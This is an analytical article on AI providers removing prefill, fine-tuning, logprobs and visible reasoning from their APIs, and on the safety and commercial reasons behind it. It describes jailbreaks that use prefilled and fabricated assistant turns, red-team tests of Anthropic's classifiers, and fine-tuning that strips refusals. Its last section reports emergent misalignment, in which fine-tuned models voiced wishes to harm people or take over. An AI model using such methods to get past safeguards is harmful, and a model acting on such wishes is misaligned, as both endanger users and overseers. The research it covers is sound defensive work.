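Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes finding safety mistakes the company may be making. He asked what Anthropic should do differently in a LessWrong thread titled *evhub's Shortform*. Ted Sanders of OpenAI suggested disabling prefill. He said that, as far as he knew, no model resisted it perfectly, and that OpenAI had disabled it "for safety" even though customers loved the control it gave them.

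Sanders hoped that all the major developers would do the same. He feared that the longer some held out, the more likely the others were to give up and serve their models in less safe configurations. This fear is plausible, since a developer that removes a popular feature on its own may lose customers to one that keeps it. OpenAI would also have benefited if a competitor had given up a feature that OpenAI lacked, though that does not make the argument wrong. Sanders thought it possible that prefill added little to what attackers could already do by other means.

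Another commenter disagreed, arguing mainly that removing prefill was not on the "cost-robustness pareto frontier", meaning that some other measure would give more protection for the same sacrifice. The commenter also thought that companies should generally not prioritise resistance to jailbreaks over other concerns, except as practice for more dangerous models, and that switching off a feature would teach them little. In the commenter's view, resistance to jailbreaks would matter more once models could give substantial help with biological weapons. Until then, the commenter tentatively favoured companies releasing versions without refusal training alongside their ordinary models. The commenter expected that removing prefill would reduce harm now but increase risk in the long term.

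The case for removing prefill depends largely on how capable the models are. A jailbroken model that can only repeat what is in a library does limited damage, and removing prefill takes a useful feature away from businesses. The same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that can guide someone through making a weapon. The commenter accepted this, so the dispute was partly about when to remove prefill.

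In a small experiment, Abhinav Pola gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions about hazardous biology after a long series of invented exchanges. Claude declined 1.5% of the questions when the invented replies carried the API's label for the model's messages, and all of them when the same kind of history appeared as plain text. Pola did not report how often the model declined with no history, so the test does not measure how much the invented replies changed the refusal rate. But the results suggest that the model treated text differently when the API presented it as the model's own.

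Pola concluded that removing prefill would be an easy way to make automated attacks harder, but his experiment used full-turn prefills. Sanders explained that he mostly meant partial-turn prefills, and that OpenAI allowed customers to write complete replies for the model. Pola's method would still have been available if Anthropic had copied OpenAI's policy.

Hubinger answered Sanders on February 3, 2025, the day Anthropic published its research on Constitutional Classifiers. He wrote that one reason Anthropic allowed prefill was that "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill". Hubinger describes his posts as his own and not as statements of company policy, but outsiders could compare the reason he gave with the company's results.

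### Whether the classifiers withstood prefill

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that starts with a written list of principles separating permitted from forbidden content. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but not recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to generate many sample requests and answers, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains one classifier on these samples to screen requests and another to screen answers.

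A classifier that screens a model's answers should still work when the answer is prefilled. Prefilling gets the model past the point where it would have refused, but the classifier is a separate model and doesn't have to continue the prefilled text.

The company mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on a wide range of forbidden questions. The accompanying paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, explains that they could let someone carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with a model. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a more efficient successor. The table combines the results from both years.

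| Test | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, with rewards for breaking it | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Improved version, automated test | 10,000 generated attacks | Success rate of 4.4%, against 86% without classifiers |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
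| Successor system, January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours | No attack got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's |

These are strong results for the classifiers in general, but Anthropic gave no separate figure for prefill in its February 2025 announcement. Pola noted that the public demonstration seemed to allow only one turn of prefill, whereas he believed that real attackers typically used hundreds. He expected Anthropic's defences to improve, but doubted that the demonstration had gathered a representative sample of attacks. One successful participant had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question, so Anthropic classed that jailbreak as only borderline universal. Feeding in parts of the answer resembles prefilling, but Anthropic does not specify whether the participant used that feature.

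The automated test allows a rough estimate of what prefill might add. Let *c* be the share of attacks that the model alone would answer, and *m* the share of those that get past the classifiers. The overall success rate is

$$s = c \times m$$

With *c* at 0.86 and *s* at 0.044, *m* is about 0.051. If the model answers a certain kind of request 2% of the time without a prefill and 50% with one, and *m* stays the same, prefilling raises the success rate with the classifiers in place from about 0.1% to 2.6%. The final rate is still low, which may be all that Hubinger meant by "robust". But prefilling makes the attack 25 times as likely to succeed, so removing it would have had some benefit even with the classifiers.

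In practice *m* would change, because attackers keep what works and discard the rest. No one passed all eight questions until five days into the demonstration. Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was harder to defend than a real service in two respects. An automated grader told participants when they had succeeded, and the company left the classifiers unchanged throughout, when normally it could have responded to new attacks.

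The classifiers also covered much less than refusal training does. The prototype screened for scientific knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and the demonstration covered only chemical weapons. Neither would have covered a prefill that got Claude to write a fraudulent email. Anthropic could reasonably regard fraud as a lesser danger, but then the classifiers were only a reason to tolerate prefill attacks on less serious subjects and did nothing to stop them.

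The classifiers were also not yet protecting ordinary customers when Hubinger wrote. Anthropic described the demonstration as a way to improve the method before using it on production systems. Until then, customers who prefilled Claude's answers faced only the company's other safeguards. The argument was therefore better as a reason not to plan on removing prefill than as an explanation of why offering it had been safe.

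Running the model with the improved classifiers took 23.7% more computing power than running it without them. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the guarded model refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests, or about 19 conversations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Removing prefill needs no extra computing power and causes no mistaken refusals, but customers who relied on it have to change their software.

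The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation, because some answers can't be judged on their own. Whether the answer "B" is harmful, for example, depends on the question. This should help with prefill too, since the customer writes part of a prefilled answer, and a classifier that looked only at the model's continuation could miss what the model was continuing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* still cautions that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

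### The change in February 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, a year and two days after Hubinger's reply. In one sentence of its *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic stated that the model does not support prefilling assistant messages. A request that ends with a partial answer now returns a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request.

The restriction came with the new model, so it did not immediately affect software that used an older one. The release notes mention it again on June 9, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which also return an error for prefilled requests. The entries for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (released on February 17), Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 do not mention prefill.

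Customers could keep using prefills for a while by staying on an older model, but Anthropic was also retiring those. Claude Haiku 3 stopped working on its API in April 2026, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June, and Opus 4.1 in August. The company gave about two months' notice for the last three. A business that kept its prefills was postponing the work of replacing them and missing out on more capable models.

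### What broke, and what customers could use instead

In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, a developer writing as ProAndMax complained that the change was sudden ("No deprecation period, just gone") and that a company with prefills scattered through its code could not fix them quickly. The fault was easy to notice because Opus 4.6 does not answer prefilled requests at all.

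The API identified a partial-turn prefill by checking whether the final message was labelled as the model's. The rule can therefore block software that was never meant to control an answer. For example, an agent framework, which calls a model repeatedly while working through a task, may resend a conversation that ends with the model's message. The API would reject that request to the new models too, and the developer would have to add a user message at the end.

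According to ProAndMax, Anthropic's migration guide recommended structured outputs or rewritten prompts. Structured outputs had been in beta testing until January 29, a week before Opus 4.6 came out. Features of this kind usually work by constrained decoding, in which software checks at each step which tokens the required format allows and rules out the others. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

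$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j}$$

and every other token gets zero. Suppose the format allows only the labels "Art" and "Sports", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10, with the rest spread over other words. Dividing each by 0.60 gives 0.83 and 0.17. At the start of a JSON answer only the opening brace is allowed, so its probability becomes 1, which is what the prefill achieved.

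Structured outputs are better than a prefill for producing clean data because they apply the format to the whole answer. A prefilled opening brace controls only the beginning, so the model may still leave out a field or add a comment after the closing brace. Structured outputs also give an attacker less control over the response. The required format may prevent the model from opening with "I cannot", but the model still generates the text in the fields and can decline there.

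Other uses of prefill were harder to replace. Prefills could help keep a role-play in character, which a required data format does little to do. Customers could also resume an answer that had been cut off by sending back the unfinished text. Both now require written instructions. From May 2026, customers of Opus 4.8 could also add standing instructions partway through a conversation. These might remind the model to stay in character, although the release notes do not present them as a substitute for prefill.

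ProAndMax wrote a small package that automates the change by intercepting the partial answer before it reaches Anthropic and turning it into a standing instruction to begin the reply with those words. The customer's software then runs again with almost no editing, but the model may not follow the instruction. Even if it did 99% of the time, a company sending 50,000 requests would get 500 answers with the wrong opening. This is inconvenient for honest customers, but it also lets the model refuse again.

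### Why Anthropic may have removed it

The release notes give no reason for the change, but safety is a plausible one. Researchers had shown that prefilling could defeat Claude's refusals, and Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 calls partial-turn prefilling the more powerful of the two kinds. The company removed that kind but still lets customers supply complete earlier replies, as one would expect if it had weighed the danger of each against its usefulness. Sanders had also given safety as OpenAI's reason for the same policy.

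The timing fits this explanation less well. Andriushchenko and colleagues published their results in April 2024, 22 months before Opus 4.6, whereas Google and OpenAI changed their APIs within about three months after researchers reported the logprob attack. Anthropic's classifiers had also just improved, so if the company still believed what Hubinger had written in 2025, it had less need to remove prefill in February 2026 than ever.

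A second explanation is that models now reason before they answer. Opus 4.6 introduced what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason about each request. At the default effort level, it reasons at length about most requests. A prefill fits badly with this because it fixes the start of the answer before the model has worked out what to say. In the multiple-choice example, a model might settle on a different form of reply while reasoning, but its answer would still have to begin with the customer's open bracket.

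Later changes fit this pattern. Customers cannot turn off reasoning in Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In September 2026, their successors also stopped accepting requests that force the model to use one of the customer's tools. Like a prefill, this setting dictates how a reply must proceed, but it is much less useful to an attacker, so safety is a weaker explanation for its removal.

However, extended reasoning does not explain why Anthropic removed prefill from Opus 4.6 altogether. The model could still answer without it, and Anthropic could have kept accepting prefills in that mode. OpenAI took this approach with logprobs, which some GPT-6 models can return only when the customer turns reasoning off. Anthropic may have preferred to have the same rule for both modes, or it may have had other reasons as well for removing prefill.

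The release of structured outputs helps explain when Anthropic removed prefill, but not why. Customers then had another way to get clean data, so the removal disrupted them less. But Anthropic could have kept offering both, as it had during the beta test. Preventing distillation is a poor explanation, since a rival can train on Claude's ordinary answers without prefilling anything.

Prefilling was probably restricted because it was a known weakness, it was becoming awkward to support in models that reason first, and a replacement for its main commercial use was ready. The published attacks probably contributed, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the 2024 logprob changes.

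Anthropic eventually adopted both measures that the LessWrong thread had treated as alternatives. Fable 5 rejects prefills, and Anthropic also runs safety classifiers on requests and on answers as the model writes them. If a classifier stops a request before the model writes anything, the customer isn't charged and can choose to have another model attempt it. Using both measures makes sense if their protections multiply, as in the estimate above. Removing prefill makes the model less likely to start a harmful answer, and the classifiers catch some of the harmful answers it still starts.

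### Where customers can still prefill

Since February 2026, at least where Anthropic's documentation is explicit, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has let customers start a reply for its newest models, but both accept complete replies that the model didn't write. Sanders hoped that all the major developers' policies would converge, and those of the two companies in the original exchange now have.

O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* complains that companies selling access to models generally withhold prefilling, logprobs and constrained decoding from developers, although all three are easily available with open-weight models. The complaint is too broad about constrained decoding, since Anthropic's structured outputs give customers much of the same benefit, but it is right about open models. Anyone who runs one controls all the text that goes into it, including the start of the answer, and no developer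 can withdraw that control after publishing the weights. Someone who wants to prefill can switch to an open model, but a prefill attack is then limited to what that model knows and can do.

Full-turn prefill would be much harder to remove from a closed model's API, because a server that keeps no memory between requests cannot distinguish a real earlier reply from an invented one. To reject invented replies, the developer would have to store every real reply or mark it in a way customers could not forge. It would also have to turn away businesses that use invented replies for legitimate purposes.

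Another defence would be for the model to recognise replies it did not write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, investigated whether leading models can do this. The ability might help a model resist an invented history like the one in Pola's experiment. But Wang and colleagues were concerned that it could distort safety research, which often inserts text into a model's earlier replies to see what the model does next. A model that noticed the insertion might behave differently than it would in a real conversation, and the test would give the wrong result.

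## 2026: OpenAI ends self-serve fine-tuning, and new limits target copying

Three months after Anthropic released its first model without prefilling, OpenAI began to close its self-serve fine-tuning platform, which had let customers start training jobs through the API on their own. It withdrew access in stages, beginning with organisations that had never used the platform. The table combines the timetable from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page with the dates when customised models stop working. The October date comes from an earlier version of that page.

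| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | New training jobs for organisations that have never fine-tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | New jobs for organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | Use of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| January 6, 2027 | New jobs for all remaining customers |
| January 14, 2027 | Use of fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |

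The October shutdown included customised versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models whose refusals researchers had undone with a few examples in 2023.

In May, OpenAI promised that existing customised models would keep working until it retired their base models, but it had not yet set a retirement date for GPT-4.1. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer expected six months' warning, the usual minimum under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI gave three months' notice on October 14. A model trained just before the January deadline will therefore work for little more than a week. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that customers will then have no OpenAI base model to retrain on. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity.

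A customised model depends on its base because fine-tuning often produces only a small set of changes to the original weights. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud, describes a method that approximates a large table of weights with a simpler one. In the usual version of this method, the new table is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *W* is the original table and *B* and *A* are two narrow tables that training fills in. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, *B* and *A* together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. This makes training cheap, but the changes are useless without the *W* they were trained for, so a customer cannot transfer them to GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends. As long as customers rely on such models, the provider has to keep the old base model running.

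### The reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning.

A customer who received the email posted two passages from it in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, but both are about the timetable. Sawers, who wrote for the blog of Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, is therefore the only source for the wording of OpenAI's reason. A developer in the other forum thread responds to the same argument about GPT-5.5 and instructions, which partly corroborates Sawers's account.

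The explanation is plausible. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it promoted the service as a way to get consistent formats and shorten prompts. Structured outputs now handle many formats, and discounts for repeated text have reduced the savings from a short prompt. Anthropic, for example, charges $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, but $0.25 when the model can reuse text it has already processed. Sending a 2,000-token instruction with 50,000 requests therefore costs $1,000 at the full price and $25 at the discounted price. These are Anthropic's prices, but they show how much less a business may now gain by training its instructions into a model.

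Some customers still used fine-tuning heavily. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee writing as davevoutila (2026) reported in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models. Such heavy use by a small number of customers fits the view of Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize, whom Sawers quotes. Voss argues that a few companies with specialist staff are training models more than ever, while most developers now improve the harness, the layer of prompts, tools and tests around a model.

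*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) raises a problem for OpenAI's argument. Large developers increasingly train their models to work with their own harnesses, which may make the models less adaptable to other harnesses. If so, a business with unusual software could need fine-tuning more than before, even though the newest models are better overall.

OpenAI may also have wanted to save computing power. One forum participant guessed that the company had set fine-tuning aside until it had spare capacity. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant quoted by Sawers, called fine-tuning too expensive, risky and time-consuming for both sellers and buyers. OpenAI has not confirmed either account, but both are compatible with its stated reason, because the company has less reason to pay for a service that keeps old models running if fewer customers need it.

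### Whether safety also mattered

Closing the service will prevent anyone from using it to train away a model's refusals, but that may not be why OpenAI is closing it. The most direct evidence of a safety motive would be a statement from the company. Less direct evidence would be a timetable that cut off the riskiest models or customers first, or an effort to stop Microsoft from selling the same access.

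OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for ending fine-tuning in its timetable or in the quoted passages of the email. The order of the closures also matched customers' use of the service more closely than the risk they posed. In July, the company cut off customers who had stopped using their fine-tuned models, although they were not obviously more dangerous than active customers. Active customers could keep training for eight months after the announcement, subject to OpenAI's existing screening and safety tests. Excluding new organisations first made it harder for an attacker to get access, but a company closing a service for commercial reasons would probably start the same way.

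OpenAI gave short notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its policy allows less than six months' notice when safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI did not say it was using this exception. The October notice also covered the ordinary versions of the models, so a concern about fine-tuning would not fully explain it.

OpenAI's choice of models is more suggestive. According to a developer in the forum discussion, supervised fine-tuning was available only for the GPT-4.1 family in May 2026. Reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model learns from grades on its answers, was available only for o4-mini. All these models dated from April 2025. OpenAI released the reasoning version of GPT-5 that August with the safeguards it uses for models with "High" capability in biology and chemistry. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological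 harm.

A company with that concern would have good reason not to let customers retrain the model. If it then offered fine-tuning only on older models, fine-tuning would become less useful as those models aged, and safety would have contributed indirectly to the service's closure. OpenAI has not made this connection, and it might also have left out GPT-5 because supporting another model was expensive or because too few customers would have used it.

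Microsoft's continued service suggests that safety was not a main reason for the closure. If OpenAI had considered customised GPT-4.1 models too dangerous, it would have had reason to want them withdrawn from Microsoft's cloud too. Contracts between the companies might have prevented a withdrawal, so this is not conclusive. On the available evidence, commercial reasons explain the closure better, though safety may have influenced which models OpenAI offered in the first place.

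### Where customers can still fine-tune closed models

Microsoft sets its own retirement dates for OpenAI's models on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. In February 2026, davevoutila announced that from April Microsoft would be the only company offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Existing customers could fine-tune these two models until at least the end of September and use the fine-tuned versions until March 31, 2027. For o4-mini and the three sizes of GPT-4.1, customers could continue fine-tuning until Microsoft retired the base model, then use their fine-tuned versions for another year.

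In May 2026, Microsoft still listed the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families for supervised fine-tuning, alongside open models such as Llama and Phi, but not GPT-5. A business leaving OpenAI's service could take its training file to Microsoft and continue fine-tuning for longer, but it would still be customising models of the same generation.

Sawers reported in May that Google still offered fine-tuning for Gemini on Vertex AI, and that Amazon still offered it for Claude on Bedrock. The Claude offering is less certain. Amazon opened Claude 3 Haiku to fine-tuning in 2024, but Anthropic retired that model from its own API in April 2026. Amazon may have kept running it, as it did with Claude Haiku 3.5 after Anthropic retired that model in February. A fine-tuning service based on Claude 3 Haiku would still be several generations behind Anthropic's current models.

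Businesses can also fine-tune open-weight models on their own computers or through another provider. OpenAI's decision does not affect them.

### Fewer settings and less visible reasoning

OpenAI's fine-tuning service had also offered customers an authorised way to copy some of one model's abilities into another, which is called distillation. In its guide to supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI suggested collecting good answers from GPT-4.1 and using them to train the smaller, cheaper GPT-4.1 mini. Both models belong to OpenAI and stay on its servers, whereas a rival that uses the answers to train its own model no longer has to pay for the original.

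Over the same months, Anthropic placed new limits on ordinary requests to Claude. It said some were meant to prevent copying but gave no reason for others.

| First model and date | New limit | Reason Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Rejects non-default sampling settings | None |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Never returns raw reasoning; encrypts it instead | Preventing distillation |
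| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Can label a blocked request as an attempt to extract reasoning | Its terms prohibit reverse engineering and duplicating outputs |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Rejects requests that force the model to use a tool | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Checks that customers have not changed the conversation before a piece of reasoning | Preventing distillation |

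The first limit covers temperature and two similar settings, top-k and top-p. Top-k restricts sampling to the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p restricts it to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a top-p of 0.9 excludes the third and raises the other two probabilities to about 0.74 and 0.26.

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also reject changes to these settings, and in August Anthropic removed all three from the message-sending methods in its Python library. Changing sampling settings was one of the attacks that worked on Llama-2 in the 2024 research on shallow alignment, but Anthropic has not linked its decision to that or any other research.

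The limit on tools affects applications in which Claude can call other software, such as a calculator or a database. A shop could previously require its chatbot to look up an order before replying. With Fable 5.1, the shop can forbid tool use or leave the choice to the model, but it cannot force a call. Anthropic recommends strict tool use or structured outputs for customers who need tool inputs to follow a fixed format. These features can ensure that a call is correctly written, but not that the model will make one.

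Anthropic had already been showing customers less of Claude's reasoning. In March 2026 it added an option to leave reasoning out of a response, which made the response arrive faster. Opus 4.7 and later models leave it out by default. Customers of Fable 5 can request a readable summary, but they pay for the reasoning even if they see none of it. Since May, the API has reported how many billed tokens were used for reasoning.

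Reasoning is valuable for distillation because it shows a new model how to reach an answer. Suppose a rival trains a model on questions *x*, with Claude's reasoning *r* and its final answers *y*. In the standard form of fine-tuning, the training loss is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t})$$

The first sum trains the model to reproduce the reasoning, and the second trains it to give the answer that follows. If a mathematics problem takes 500 tokens of reasoning and five tokens of answer, the first sum has 100 times as many terms. Without the reasoning, the rival can still train on the answers, but its model has to learn how to reach them without examples of the steps.

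### How preserved thinking works

Claude can build on its earlier reasoning only if the customer sends that reasoning back. The API returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software stores and includes with the next request. The customer cannot read the block, but Anthropic's server can decrypt it for the model.

Anthropic explains in *Preserved thinking*, a help page for customers, that some users could get around the encryption by altering the earlier conversation. The company calls this a common and publicly documented technique in distillation campaigns, some of which use thousands of fake accounts.

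The new check detects such changes. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, the API ties each thinking block to everything that came before it, including the standing instructions, the available tools and all earlier messages. If a customer tells Claude to answer in French, receives a thinking block, and then changes the original instruction to German, the block no longer matches its conversation and the API can reject the request. Customers can instead have the API remove the affected blocks, but Claude then answers without that reasoning and may have to redo some of the work.

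Anthropic does not explain how the server recognises a change. A common method is to calculate a short code from the conversation and the block with a secret key:

$$c = \mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{earlier conversation}, \text{thinking block})$$

MAC stands for message authentication code, and *k* is the key. When the customer sends the block back, the server recalculates the code and compares it with the original. Changing one word produces a different code, and a customer without the key cannot work out the correct one. This would let the server check a conversation without storing a copy.

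The same technique could detect replies that Claude did not write, but Anthropic has not applied it that way. The check protects Claude's reasoning, but customers can still prefill full turns. They can add a reply from another company's model to the end of a conversation, and Claude's earlier thinking blocks remain valid.

The restriction also affects honest customers, especially those whose software runs long tasks. Such software often replaces old messages with a summary to save space, adds reminders, or changes the available tools partway through. Anthropic now offers its own versions of these functions that keep the thinking blocks valid. It expects summarising to be the most common reason customers have to change their software.

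The restriction makes it harder to remove private information. A business that deletes a customer's address from an old message must also delete every thinking block after the address first appeared. Claude can continue, but without the reasoning in those blocks. For other businesses the restriction may save money, since the server can more easily reuse an unchanged conversation at the discounted price.

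Anthropic introduced the check gradually. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. The company began with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every API account. It also applies to customers who use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so customers cannot avoid it by switching to one of those suppliers.

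Anthropic also limits where customers can use a thinking block in two ways. Some older or less capable models cannot read reasoning from more advanced ones, which Anthropic says protects against moving that reasoning to models with weaker safeguards. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 versions of Sonnet and Haiku, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account. Anthropic says this is meant to protect private information that the hidden reasoning in a leaked conversation could contain, and to stop banned distillers from continuing with the same material under a new account.

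### Whether copied models lack safeguards

With the earlier restrictions, it was usually unclear whether a safety measure also had a commercial purpose. Here Anthropic openly says it wants to prevent copying, which threatens its business, and adds a safety argument. It warns that a model trained on Claude's reasoning can gain abilities it would otherwise lack, but not Anthropic's protections against cyberattacks and weapons development.

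A rival that trains on Claude's answers does not obtain the safeguards that are separate from the model, such as Anthropic's safety classifiers, its logs and its power to ban an account. If the rival publishes its own model's weights, nobody can reliably impose such controls on the copies.

Another model can learn from Claude's refusals as well as its answers, so a developer who trains on both could copy some of Claude's caution along with its abilities. But successful answers are more useful for building a more capable model, and a dataset that contains only those gives the new model no examples of when to refuse.

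The 2023 study by Qi, Zeng and colleagues offers some independent evidence. One of their harmless datasets, Alpaca, consisted of instructions and answers that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model. Training Llama-2 to copy these useful answers was therefore a modest form of distillation, and it weakened Llama-2's existing safeguards.

However, the experiment was not designed to test Anthropic's argument. Llama-2 was a small model, and the training data contained no hidden reasoning. The researchers also tested the model straight after training, whereas a company that distils a model for commercial use can add its own refusal training and classifiers before release. The danger depends on whether the copier adds these safeguards and on how useful the copied abilities would be to someone planning an attack.

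Anthropic would have a commercial reason to adopt preserved thinking even if every copied model were safe. It applies the check most widely to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are attractive for rivals to copy and may also be more dangerous if misused, so either a commercial or a safety motive could explain its choice of models.

The check also does not prevent all distillation. A rival can still buy access to Claude and train on its final answers unless Anthropic detects and bans the account.

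## What outside researchers and auditors lost, and what replaced it

Most outside researchers reach closed models through the same API as businesses, so they lost the same features. They had used logprobs to detect when a provider changed a model, fine-tuning to see how training on one subject affects behaviour on others, and prefills to see what a model would write if it did not refuse. Developers run access programmes for researchers, and governments test some models before release, but public descriptions of these arrangements rarely mention the lost features.

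### Noticing that a model has changed

A provider can alter a model, or the hardware it runs on, without telling anyone. Businesses that build on an API, regulators who assess a model once, and researchers who want others to repeat their experiments all expect the model to stay the same until the provider announces a change. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with altered standing instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

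Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which they presented at ICLR in 2026, showed how a customer can watch for such changes very cheaply. They send the model the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the logprobs of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, because the server processes requests in batches and on different chips. The researchers therefore take several readings in each of two periods, average them, and calculate

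$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where *n* is the number of tokens and the two *ā* terms are a token's average logprob in each period. Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of -0.41, -1.41 and -2.41 in one week and -0.48, -1.31 and -2.21 in the next. The differences are 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20, so *S* is about 0.12. To find out whether that is more than ordinary variation, the researchers pool all the readings, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate *S* many times. If only three of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.12 or more, something has probably changed.

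In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, or the removal of about one weight in a thousand. A method that compared the text of 50-token answers reliably detected the removal of weights only when half of them were gone. All the methods performed poorly on LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model much less. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model once an hour costs $0.14 a year with the first method, compared with $146 for the method that compares text.

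Chauvin and colleagues then took hourly readings for over four months from 189 endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of one model. They flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be especially stable. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes, so monitoring can also support a provider's claim that its models are stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The 37 changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and the test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

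In the example, the probability of the leading token fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Without logprobs, a customer would have to count how often the model wrote that token and would need roughly 2,000 requests in each period for an 80% chance of noticing the fall. Chauvin and colleagues used ten requests in each period for their benchmark. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, returned logprobs. OpenAI has since stopped offering them on its most capable models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a low-cost test that also uses the first token of the answer and requires no special access.

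Chauvin and colleagues argue that logprobs make providers more accountable, and hope that customers will demand them. Finlayson and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024. Giving logprobs only to approved researchers would be a poor substitute for public access, because a provider could serve them one model and its customers another. A provider could also cheat an ordinary customer by recognising the monitoring requests and returning stored logprobs, but Chauvin and colleagues expect that getting caught would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

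### A discovery made through the fine-tuning API

In 2025, Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when they asked it about unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. A version trained on secure code did not show it.

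How often models gave malicious answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study's rate of 20% came from eight questions selected because their answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. A model that gives a malicious answer to one innocent question in 17 would still worry any business using it, and OpenAI's tests of harmful requests were not designed to find this problem.

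OpenAI's own researchers followed up the discovery in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had refusal training, so it cannot simply be a loss of refusals. Rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers had a similar result.

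They then searched 2.1 million patterns of GPT-4o's internal activity and identified ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. Further training on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Outsiders could discover the misalignment through the API, but tracing it to these patterns required access to the model's internal activity.

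Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the misalignment caused by insecure-code training in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models. They trained each open model on secure and insecure code twice, with different random seeds, and compared the results on 240 prompts that did not invite a harmful answer. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with over 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned both times. Three other models became significantly more misaligned with only one of the two seeds. Researchers who tried the experiment only on small open models might well have missed the effect.

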